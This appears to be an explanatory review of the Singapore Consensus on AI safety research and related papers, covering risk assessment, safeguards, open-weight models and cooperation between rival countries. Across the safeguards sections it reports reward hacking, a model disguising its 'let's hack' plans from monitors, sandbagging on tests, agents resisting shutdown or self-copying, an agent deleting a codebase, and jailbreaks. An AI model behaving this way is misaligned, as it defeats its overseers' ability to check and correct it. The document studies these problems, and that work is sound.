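Fixing the rule beforehand stopped the company from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results. Its numbers still rest on judgement, and Gupta and colleagues settled some other cut-offs in discussion with their experts. The rule also requires proof of danger, and with only 35 to 49 people in each group for each kind of weapon, a real uplift could have gone undetected in the other three.

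*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold for new findings, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, along with confidence intervals. A strict threshold reduces false alarms, which makes sense for a scientific claim. It could be a mistake in a decision about safeguards, where missing a danger may do much more harm than a false alarm.

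Better measurement can make risk estimates more precise, but it cannot determine how much risk a society should accept. At present, developers mostly decide that themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

### Harm to society and loss of control

The Consensus asks for field tests, which study AI in real settings, because laboratory tests cannot show how millions of people will use a system. Song's team compared field tests to drug trials, which start small and expand as researchers learn about side effects. Records of ordinary use can also give early warning. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported on it. AI's effects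 on jobs or politics remain hard to separate from the effects of everything else that is changing.

Loss of control is even harder to measure because researchers have no past cases to count. The 2025 edition looked at the capabilities a system would need, such as evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power, and at its tendency to use them. Song's team also wanted researchers to estimate how likely each method of control is to work. A group at MIT had outlined how to do this when weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

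By 2026, researchers had run more experiments testing whether agents could copy themselves, resist being shut down or improve the software around them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues treat the results as early evidence about single components, and judge that current systems still lack the capabilities for a full loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is.

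The 2026 edition also gives more space to ways humans could lose control without an AI system first resisting it. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or AI systems might gradually gain economic and political influence until humans have little left. Testing a single model before release would reveal little about this gradual shift, so researchers would have to track how far companies and governments hand over real decisions to AI.

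### Acting before the evidence is complete

All these gaps worsen the evidence dilemma, which is the choice between acting early on measures that may not work and waiting while people stay exposed. Song's team warned in 2025 that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk. The 2026 edition says that waiting for clear evidence can lead to "systematic neglect of certain risks". The risks that are hardest to measure are the most likely to be neglected.

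Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. If the models were harmless, the companies spent money on unnecessary safeguards and may have inconvenienced legitimate biologists. Those are fairly small harms compared with a mass-casualty attack, but the argument for acting without proof is weaker for more drastic measures, such as stopping development.

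For risks that have not yet materialised, the Consensus recommends structured methods from other industries. In probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use, analysts break an accident into a chain of failures, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates. In the Delphi method, experts answer several rounds of questions to see whether their judgements converge. AI developers do not yet use such methods widely. They also have much less experience of failure than nuclear engineers, so their estimates would depend more on opinion.

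A safety case is meant to bring this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. In the invented example, the company might claim that its model gives beginners an uplift of less than 15 points. The study of 100 people would not support that claim, and the study of 1,000 would support it only for sewing machines. The company would still have to argue that the stand-in task resembles the dangerous one, that the model did not underperform because it detected the test, and that the result applies to the version it plans to release. It could also argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the uplift were larger. The safety case would open each assumption to criticism, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

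### Checking the company as well as the model

Both editions ask researchers to assess whole systems, including the company that runs the model, because test results only help if someone acts on them. When staff discover worrying behaviour, the risk depends partly on whether they tell senior managers and whether the managers respond. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long studied whether a system stays safe when someone makes a mistake, an insider causes damage or a part fails, but such audits are uncommon in AI. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that some companies had revised their safety frameworks after crossing their own earlier thresholds. A threshold offers little protection if a company can move it when a model reaches it, although a revision may also correct a poor first guess.

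Outside evaluators could check such decisions, but they need access to systems that companies guard closely. Both editions say that, ideally, the evaluator could not copy the model and the developer could not see exactly which tests the evaluator ran. This would protect the company's property and make it harder for the company to prepare for the tests. Researchers know how to build parts of such a system, but they have yet to work out how much access each kind of test requires, and companies use only some of the available methods.

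*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company on company-managed devices to reduce the risk of data leaks. They could then study internal procedures as well as finished models, and judge whether today's safety methods will still work on the models of the next three to twelve months. For that they would need a large budget for experiments and about as much expertise as the company's own senior safety researchers.

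## What safeguards does the Singapore Consensus want developed?

Risk assessment can reveal that an AI system is dangerous, but making it safer takes other work. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus divides that work into two areas. Development covers what engineers do before they release a system, and control covers how people monitor it and intervene afterwards. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which aims to limit the damage when development and control fail.

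### How the layers fit together

Both editions use defence in depth, a model from safety engineering. Since any safeguard can fail, engineers use several, so that one may catch what another misses. Extra safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

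The line between development and control depends on what counts as the system. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter is a control if the system is the language model alone, but building it is part of development if the system is the finished product, which includes the filter. (The caption mixes up the numbers of the areas, but this is the reading that fits the paper's definitions.) The difference matters in practice when a company offers a model for download, because users can run the model without the filter.

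### Specification and validation: is it the right system?

The Consensus splits development into steps that engineers use in other fields. Specification means defining how the system should behave. Validation means checking whether that definition and the finished system meet the needs of users, the developer and society. Verification means checking that the system matches the definition. A chatbot specified to tell people what they like to hear would pass verification if it did so, but it could still fail validation.

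Specification is hard because developers usually train a system with a score that only approximates what they want. In reward hacking, the system raises the score without doing the intended job. Tegmark and colleagues describe a model that wrote "let's hack" and then produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Punishing visible signs of bad behaviour can therefore make it harder to detect.

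One proposed remedy is an "assistance game", in which the system treats the user's goals as uncertain and tries to learn them instead of pursuing a fixed score. This works best if the user's goals are stable. But people change their minds and want incompatible things, and Casper and Mindermann note in the 2026 edition that researchers still do not know how to define someone's true goals in such cases.

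People also disagree about how AI should behave. Both editions call this problem fundamentally unsolvable and look for fair ways to manage it, such as voting. The 2026 edition adds a warning about "pluralism washing", where technical work on representing many viewpoints distracts from the question of who has power over AI.

A rule can be hard to write even when people agree on what to forbid. The same laboratory protocol may serve both useful and harmful research, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Some developers now publish long specifications or "constitutions" for their models. These let outsiders criticise the intended behaviour, but they do not show that the model will behave that way.

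By 2026 the consequences of poor specification were easier to see. Casper and Mindermann link chatbots' tendency to affirm users' beliefs to psychosis and suicides among vulnerable people. They want developers to screen for a wide range of unexpected problems before release.

### Design and training: building the system

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers can remove dangerous material from the text beforehand. After pretraining, they train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

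Users can often get around those refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model themselves and train it on the attacks that succeed. This helps, but a large 2025 competition still produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. Casper and Mindermann also report that developers have greatly increased the effort a successful attack requires. That may be enough to stop casual users, but it gives less protection against skilled groups with plenty of time.

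Another approach is to build systems that lack some of the properties that make AI dangerous. Tegmark and colleagues single out autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control, while a system with high levels of all three properties is the hardest to control.

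Engineers can limit each property separately:

- To limit autonomy, they can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can affect. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, the kind of accident a sandbox is meant to contain.
- To limit generality, they can use "unlearning", which suppresses a model's knowledge of a chosen subject. Current methods make models safer but also remove some legitimate uses, and attackers can often recover the knowledge.
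- To limit intelligence, they can give simple jobs to weaker models. Many everyday requests, such as summarising a document, do not need the most capable system available.

These limits are easiest to accept for narrow jobs. They conflict with many developers' goal of selling an agent that can do almost anything on a user's computer.

### Verification: was it built right?

Engineers verify a system partly by red-teaming, which means attacking it to find flaws. Like other tests, red-teaming cannot rule out undiscovered flaws, so the Consensus also calls for methods for inspecting the model's internals or proving mathematically that it has certain properties.

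Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model represents ideas and computes its answers. With good enough methods, researchers might recognise deception inside a model or check whether unlearning had really removed dangerous knowledge. By 2026 some developers were using interpretability to supplement their safety tests. Casper and Mindermann are cautious about its value because researchers don't yet know how often it beats simpler methods.

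Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under certain assumptions, would give the strongest assurance. Tegmark and colleagues describe several ways to achieve it. Engineers could translate part of what a model has learned into ordinary computer code and prove that the code is correct. They could also build a precise model of how the AI affects its surroundings, or assemble a system from small parts they have already verified.

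Their own example shows why this is difficult. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she cannot write down how she recognises her mother's face. Much of what makes modern AI useful is like the second skill. According to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, approaches that guarantee safety were still at an early stage in 2025. The 2026 edition gives them less space and concludes that current methods cannot support strong claims about how the most advanced systems will behave. Proofs about the software around a model, such as the code that contains it, are a more modest goal. Even a perfect proof would not solve the validation problem, because a system can meet a bad specification exactly.

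The 2025 edition also recommends testing safety methods on "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately make faulty, much as medical researchers give mice a disease. A researcher might train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger, then ask another team to find the fault. If that team fails, its method would probably miss a similar fault in a real system. Success is less conclusive, because a fault that arises naturally may look different.

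### Control after release

Once an AI system is in use, monitors can inspect users' prompts, the system's answers, its written reasoning and some of its internal activity. When something looks wrong, software can block an answer, or a person can take over or shut the system down. Most leading AI systems have some monitoring like this, although its quality varies.

Attackers can fool monitors, and developers can accidentally make them less reliable. A model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, as the "let's hack" model did. Even without such training, a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually led to its answer. The 2025 edition covers this problem under verification, and the 2026 edition moves it to control, which suggests that developers had come to rely heavily on written reasoning for everyday monitoring.

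The hardest case is a system that is more capable than the people watching it and tries to escape their control. In scalable oversight, weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. One method is debate, in which two strong systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, though it is unclear whether this would still work with systems far beyond human ability. Another proposal is to have an AI that pursues no goals of its own estimate whether an agent's next action would be harmful, and block the action if so.

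Casper and Mindermann also object that better oversight can help a company build more powerful systems, including ones that people can no longer reliably monitor themselves. They warn against "safetywashing", in which developers call work safety research although it brings no net gain in safety. Oversight research can still be useful, but its benefit depends on whether developers use it to supervise their existing systems or to justify building riskier ones.

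### What changed in 2026

The 2026 edition gives higher priority to misuse, open-weight models and the use of AI to supervise other AI. On misuse, Casper and Mindermann report that new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They cite an Internet Watch Foundation estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They also cite a Unicef figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

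The percentages show the direction of change better than its size, because a 26,000% rise in a year implies a small starting number. The software figure counts flaws that someone found, and defenders can repair the flaws they find. The Unicef figure is the most direct evidence of harm to people.

Open-weight models became a priority because they were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. If the gap holds, within about a year they will match the closed models whose biological and cyber risks companies could not rule out, but they will lack safeguards that reliably stay in place. Casper and Mindermann write that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible "within months or years". They give no probability, so the warning is best read as a reason to prepare.

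Companies had also begun to use their own AI throughout their organisations, including to build new models, run safety tests and supervise other systems. Nobody has a reliable way to verify that the supervising AI is trustworthy. If it is built from a model similar to the one it supervises, it could share that model's weaknesses and add little protection. Staff may also gradually lose track of how their company's oversight works.

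To track this trend, the 2026 edition calls for measurements that hardly exist yet, including how much research companies hand over to AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps up with automated work on new capabilities.

The 2025 edition gave societal resilience only one paragraph. Casper and Mindermann explain that it later became its own area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Some of its content moved from the control area, which already covered tools for tracking models and identifying AI-generated content in 2025. The newer material covers preparing likely targets, responding to incidents and creating institutions for an economy in which AI agents deal with one another.

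### Ten principles for AI agents

Agents need safeguards of their own because they act directly on other systems, often with little supervision. Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors discuss the maturity of the ten principles in general terms in the companion report, and the last column below summarises their remarks.

| Principle | What it requires | State of practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task needs | Mature: governments and developers largely agree, and several developers enforce it |
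| Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted, and for whom | Fairly mature: cloud companies offer it, but short-lived agents are hard to identify |
| Auditability | Keep records that reveal any tampering | Fairly mature: regulators are converging on a common baseline |
| Validated deployment | Before release, test an agent to a standard that suits its autonomy and setting | Developing: few established methods |
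| Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Developing: attacks through outside tools are a weak point |
| Multi-agent stability | Stop failures from spreading between agents | Largely a research problem |
| Runtime assurance | Check that a running agent still behaves as it did when approved | Developing: monitoring tools exist, but an agent's memory can change its behaviour |
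| Interruptibility | Let people pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does | Mixed: stopping an agent is better understood than undoing its actions |
| Legibility | Make an agent's decisions understandable to people | Mixed: many rules require it, but written reasoning can mislead |
| Human oversight | Require human decisions at set points, depending on the stakes | Mixed: common, but people tire of approving requests |

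The mature principles mostly come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have been restricting access and keeping logs for decades. The research problems come from what is new about agents, such as their ability to hand work to other agents. Two agents that are each safe alone can still fail when they interact, and companies may be reluctant to let competitors test how their products work together.

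Human oversight is a widely used safeguard, but it can weaken in practice. Many products ask the user to confirm important actions, and users who see many such requests begin to approve them without reading. The companion report suggests reserving human attention for actions that are risky or irreversible, and giving agents more freedom only after they have proved reliable. This would reduce interruptions, but safety would then depend on correctly recognising the risky actions.

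The companion report is stronger evidence of what companies recommend than of what works. It relies heavily on the companies' descriptions of their own products, and similar advice from several companies does not prove that it prevents accidents. The report also leaves out agents that work as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goals. The Consensus has to rely on better specification and oversight for those agents.

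### An open-weight model: filtering the training data

Layered safeguards are harder to apply to an open-weight model because its developer loses control of it at release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, the company returned users to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also switch off any external filter, and the developer cannot see what they do.

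Developers can start making such a model safer before training, when they choose its data. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text about potentially dangerous biology.

Their filter worked in two stages. It first searched each document for words on a list, and about 92% contained too few to need further checks. A small AI model then checked the rest to identify which to remove, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team also tried a stricter version that removed everything the word list had flagged, including many harmless documents.

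The team measured the result with biology questions that are related to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. When they tested each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models' general abilities showed no loss.

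O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on new data. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. That was over ten times better than the safeguards the team had added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology quickly weakened those later safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

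This is good evidence that filtering can work, but the models were small and the team had not tried to make them competitive. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need much stricter filtering. Casper helped lead both this experiment and the writing of the 2026 edition, so the edition's support for filtering is not an independent judgement of the result.

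Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has not produced lasting protection against toxic language or a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, and has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics. One study found it ineffective in gpt-oss, and companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to explain why the results differ. Filtering is especially difficult in cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

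### An open-weight model: resisting tampering

Filtering needs to be combined with another safeguard, because a model that never learned a fact can still use it if a user supplies a document containing it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models summaries of relevant biology papers, the models answered questions about them well.

The team closed this gap with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts how a model processes a dangerous subject. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when the document they were given contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking protected against different attacks, as defence in depth requires. But when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the document, every combination of defences failed. An attacker who has the weights can defeat the safeguards one after another, so their failure rates should not be multiplied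 as if they were independent.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such a document could often read it without a model's help. That reduces the added danger, though less so for beginners who need help understanding the document or combining it with other sources.

The 2025 edition also suggested teaching models false but harmless information about dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues tried this a few months later and found no convincing improvement over filtering. Some of the false documents even raised the models' test scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biology in general. The failure may partly reflect how the team wrote the documents, so it does not rule out the idea.

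Other kinds of tamper resistance have improved from a low starting point. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues reported that a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning could often undo the best methods. By 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, the best unlearning methods withstood several hundred steps. Filtering did much better, at 10,000 steps, but those attacks took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a well-funded group could continue for far longer. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make this expensive.

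### An open-weight model: testing, release and tracing

Before release, developers can attack their own model as a hostile user would, by fine-tuning it for harm, since tests of the unmodified model reveal little about what it could become. Few developers do this, and researchers do not know how to estimate the worst a determined attacker could achieve. A developer can also release a model in stages, first offering it through its own servers and watching for unexpected uses. This lets the developer change course, but only until the weights are public.

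Once models are released, tracing tools can help investigators find out where a harmful one came from. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, or train the model to give a recognisable response to a secret prompt. Even without a watermark, researchers can compare two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

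Tracing does not prevent any of this. People can remove or obscure the marks, and researchers are still studying how well they survive fine-tuning. Tegmark and colleagues compare the marks to fingerprints, which are useful to the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them. Even a perfect match would identify only the original model, so investigators would still have to find the person who used it.

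### An open-weight model: preparing for misuse

The last layer assumes that someone will try to misuse the model and may succeed. Its safeguards protect the target and the supplies an attacker needs, so they can work whichever model the attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers exploit them. Governments can prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and companies can report serious incidents so that others can learn from them.

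An attacker cannot remove these safeguards by fine-tuning a model, so they are a valuable complement to the earlier layers. But they have gaps. DNA screening does not stop cyberattacks, and a software patch protects only those who install it. Labels and detectors can expose some deepfakes, but a victim may suffer even when everyone knows the image is fake.

Researchers also have less evidence about this layer than about training data. O'Brien's team could train two models and compare them, but researchers can't rerun a pandemic to see which preparations worked. Casper and Mindermann observe that resilience improves with practice, but that there are few chances to practise. They recommend learning from smaller emergencies before more capable models arrive, beginning with the wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks they expected in 2026.

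## Why would rival countries share safety research?

In the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues argue that a company or country can gain by sharing some safety research with its competitors. They call such research an area of mutual interest. A country that leads in AI has good reasons to keep its other research secret, but some safety results offer little competitive advantage, so it loses little by sharing them. Accidents and crimes involving AI also cross borders, so a country is safer when its rivals' systems are safe. For example, a model that helps criminals break into banks endangers banks everywhere, no matter who built it.

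Tegmark and colleagues give several examples: risk thresholds, warnings that a new system could help criminals, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management practices fail. The 2026 edition adds others, including filters that remove dangerous material from training data and technical standards for AI agents. Its main definition of the term is also looser, covering research on which developers can collaborate with little risk, whereas the 2025 definition covered research they would find it in their own interest to share. Low risk alone is not a reason to cooperate, although the note for policymakers still describes such research as serving everyone.

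Countries may do too little AI safety work even when everyone would benefit from it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare AI safety to a stable climate, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped protect it. A developer pays the full cost of its safety work while the benefits spread to others, so each developer is tempted to leave the work to someone else. A great power may gain enough from safety to pay for it alone, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers can intensify an AI race.

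### Boeing and Airbus

Tegmark and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying in any plane, so each manufacturer benefits when the other's planes are safe. Similarly, a serious AI accident could reduce trust in all AI products.

Aviation relies heavily on compulsory sharing of accident data, although Tegmark and colleagues describe the sharing as voluntary. Countries investigate crashes under an international convention, and regulators require manufacturers to report serious defects, so each company knows that its competitors have to disclose problems too. AI has no comparable international system.

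A plane crash is also hard to hide, while a developer may be the only one to know that its model misbehaved. A report on a faulty engine part rarely helps anyone attack an aircraft, but a detailed account of how a model carried out a cyberattack could help the next attacker. Finally, Boeing and Airbus are based in allied countries, while the United States and China are rivals that both expect AI to have military uses. Either may care more about staying ahead than about a shared benefit.

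### When rivals have cooperated before

The Consensus's argument about mutual interest relies on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper's 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, who helped to lead the Consensus, and two staff of Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, so it is not an independent check on the Consensus. None of the 22 worked at a Chinese institution, so the paper mainly reflects how Western researchers see the risks.

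Bucknall and colleagues begin with past cooperation between rivals. Rivals sometimes cooperate because neither can manage a danger alone, as when the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also cooperate to reduce uncertainty, as under the Open Skies Treaty, when countries flew unarmed planes over each other's territory using certified sensors with an agreed resolution. And they cooperate to share costs, as the United States and Russia did on the International Space Station.

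The closest precedent for sharing safety research dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The Americans gained from this even if they got nothing in return, since an accidental Soviet launch could have started a war. Early versions were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, whereas many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology they protect.

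### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing the research.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

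They then rate these risks for four kinds of research. Verification here means checking any claims that others make about their AI systems, including whether they are keeping to an agreement, which is broader than its meaning in engineering.

| Research area | Examples | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
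| Verification | Confirming which data trained a model; checking how AI chips are used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks; a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software; an international computing cluster | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
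| Evaluations | More reliable tests; joint testing of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be well suited to cooperation. They consider infrastructure and evaluations harder to cooperate on, but do not advise countries to avoid them. Shared testing software can be fairly harmless, for example, while a shared computing cluster could serve a partner's military projects.

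The ratings are informed judgements rather than the results of a formula or experiment. The paper also leaves out the benefits of each kind of research, so the areas where it rates cooperation least dangerous may not be the most useful ones. Protocols score best partly because they mostly contain common knowledge. Even they carry a political risk, since countries and companies sometimes use technical standards to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese firms promoting telecommunications standards that China then applied to foreign companies, though they consider such misuse an exception.

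The Consensus cites this paper in support of sharing "certain" risk evaluations. Rivals can jointly test whether a model produces false or biased statements without revealing military secrets, but tests of whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons draw on sensitive expertise. The 2026 edition treats these tests as the most urgent, though they are among the hardest to share. Bucknall and colleagues also do not rate many other priorities in the Consensus, such as training models to resist attacks or inspecting how they work inside.

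### Sharing a warning or a method

Tegmark and colleagues give an example of how a company might want to share one part of a safety finding but withhold another. If the company finds that a new system could help criminals around the world, it may want to warn others so they can prepare. But it may not want to share the methods that draw out the dangerous ability, because a rival could use them to make its own models more capable.

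Methods for testing AI models can also help people make them more capable. In one harmless case, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Such a prompt helps testers discover the most a model can do, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers now build it into some of their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants to develop that ability, because it measures their progress.

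Game theory makes the difference clearer. Suppose that countries A and B each have a finding to share or withhold. The numbers are invented:

- A warning makes both countries safer, which is worth 3 points to each, but the country that shares it loses 1 point of competitive advantage to the other.
- A method for drawing out dangerous abilities brings each country only 1 point of safety and costs the sharer 3 points of advantage, which the other gains.
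- Incident records are useful only if both countries contribute. Pooled records are worth 4 points to each, while a country that contributes alone loses 1 point to the other.

The table gives A's total. B faces the same choice.

| A's choice | B's choice | Warning | Method | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Share | Withhold | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Withhold | Share | 4 | 4 | 1 |
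| Withhold | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A should share its warning whatever B does, since 6 is better than 4 and 2 is better than 0. A always does better by withholding the method. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 0, although they would have had 2 each if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A should share incident records if it expects B to share and withhold them otherwise, which makes this a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on game theory, likewise treats races for capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

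A country benefits from sharing a warning or a method when the safety it gains is worth more than the advantage it gives away. Governments can disagree about how much each is worth. A government that expects AI to decide future wars will value even a small advantage highly. If a method is likely to reach criminals, sharing it could make both countries less safe, so neither would want to share it even if it trusted the other completely.

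### Warnings can also speed up a race

Warnings are less simple than the table suggests, because a developer's discovery of a danger also gives its competitors information. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. Competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

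Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses this case to introduce a mathematical model of two competing laboratories. One has found evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The other then decides whether to speed up its research. The first laboratory gains a benefit *b* because defenders respond to the warning, pays a cost *k* to prepare it, and loses *K* if its rival speeds up, which happens with probability *x*. It publishes if

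*b* − *Kx* > *k*

Suppose *b* is 3, *k* is 1 and *K* is 4. If the rival has a 25% chance of speeding up, the benefit minus the expected loss is 2, so publishing is worthwhile. At 75%, the difference is 0, so the laboratory doesn't publish.

In Ding's model, the laboratories with the most advanced AI systems publish less often because they have the most to lose. This is a problem for safety, since their systems are also more likely to produce dangerous findings. Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings leads to more warnings, but it can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one.

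Still, Ding's results mostly support sharing warnings. If a laboratory publishes only to prevent an accident that would harm it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even when some of them spur a rival to move faster. Outside rewards can undo this result by leading a laboratory to publish a warning that does more to speed up the race than to prevent an accident. Adding a confidential channel can make rivals react less often to public warnings. The system for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China were discussing in September 2026 could provide such a channel between governments. However, the model is theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

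### Capabilities and secrets

Safety research can make AI more powerful as well as safer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it both better behaved and more useful. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may require advanced AI to work, so a country could not share them without also sharing capabilities.

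One option is for rival countries to share only research that does little to help anyone build a better model, such as a method for proving how much computing power a company used in training. This works for verification and many standards, but it excludes research that would directly improve the behaviour of powerful models, which rivals may want most.

In a mathematical model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories have less reason to race if they immediately publish all their capability findings, because none gains a private lead. Keeping research private would restore the incentive to race, and countries would have to decide whether foreign laboratories could use the published results. The proposal is very different from sharing selected safety findings, and governments that treat AI as a strategic asset are unlikely to accept it.

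Secrecy is a problem even when the research does not improve AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak, which no government would willingly tell a rival. The rivals could still agree on general methods and each apply them at home. They could also write common standards for protecting models from theft while keeping their own security arrangements private, as countries already do with encryption standards.

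Ordinary scientific contact continues despite these concerns. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. China became the United States' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These collaborations show that researchers can find topics they are free to discuss, but not whether the most sensitive work is safe to share.

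### What if a rival takes and gives nothing back?

A country's reasons for sharing depend on what it is sharing. A warning may be worth sharing even if the country gets nothing in return, as with permissive action links. To share incident records, a country needs some confidence that its rival will contribute too. If the research creates a prisoner's dilemma, the country needs a reason to believe that a rival who withholds research now will be worse off later.

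Rivals can have a reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that want profits but would both suffer from a disaster. The leading company races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its competitor catches up. The threat of a future race can make restraint worthwhile today.

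The model concerns companies slowing down, so it only indirectly supports research cooperation between countries. A similar threat could work for sharing, with each country contributing only as long as the other does. But each would have to notice when the other stopped. A missing report is easy to notice, but a country may never learn that a report it received left out the most important finding.

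### Checking a rival's claims

Verification research aims to let countries check more of what their rivals tell them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on the existing literature and 18 interviews with experts to examine how countries could oversee projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months. An inspector would have to establish that a country had described its known projects truthfully and that it had no secret ones. They identify six largely independent ways to help do this:

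| Method | How it could work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of what they have done | Countries may distrust the chips' suppliers, and existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all activity | Technical problems remain, and checking needs separate, trusted computers |
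| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
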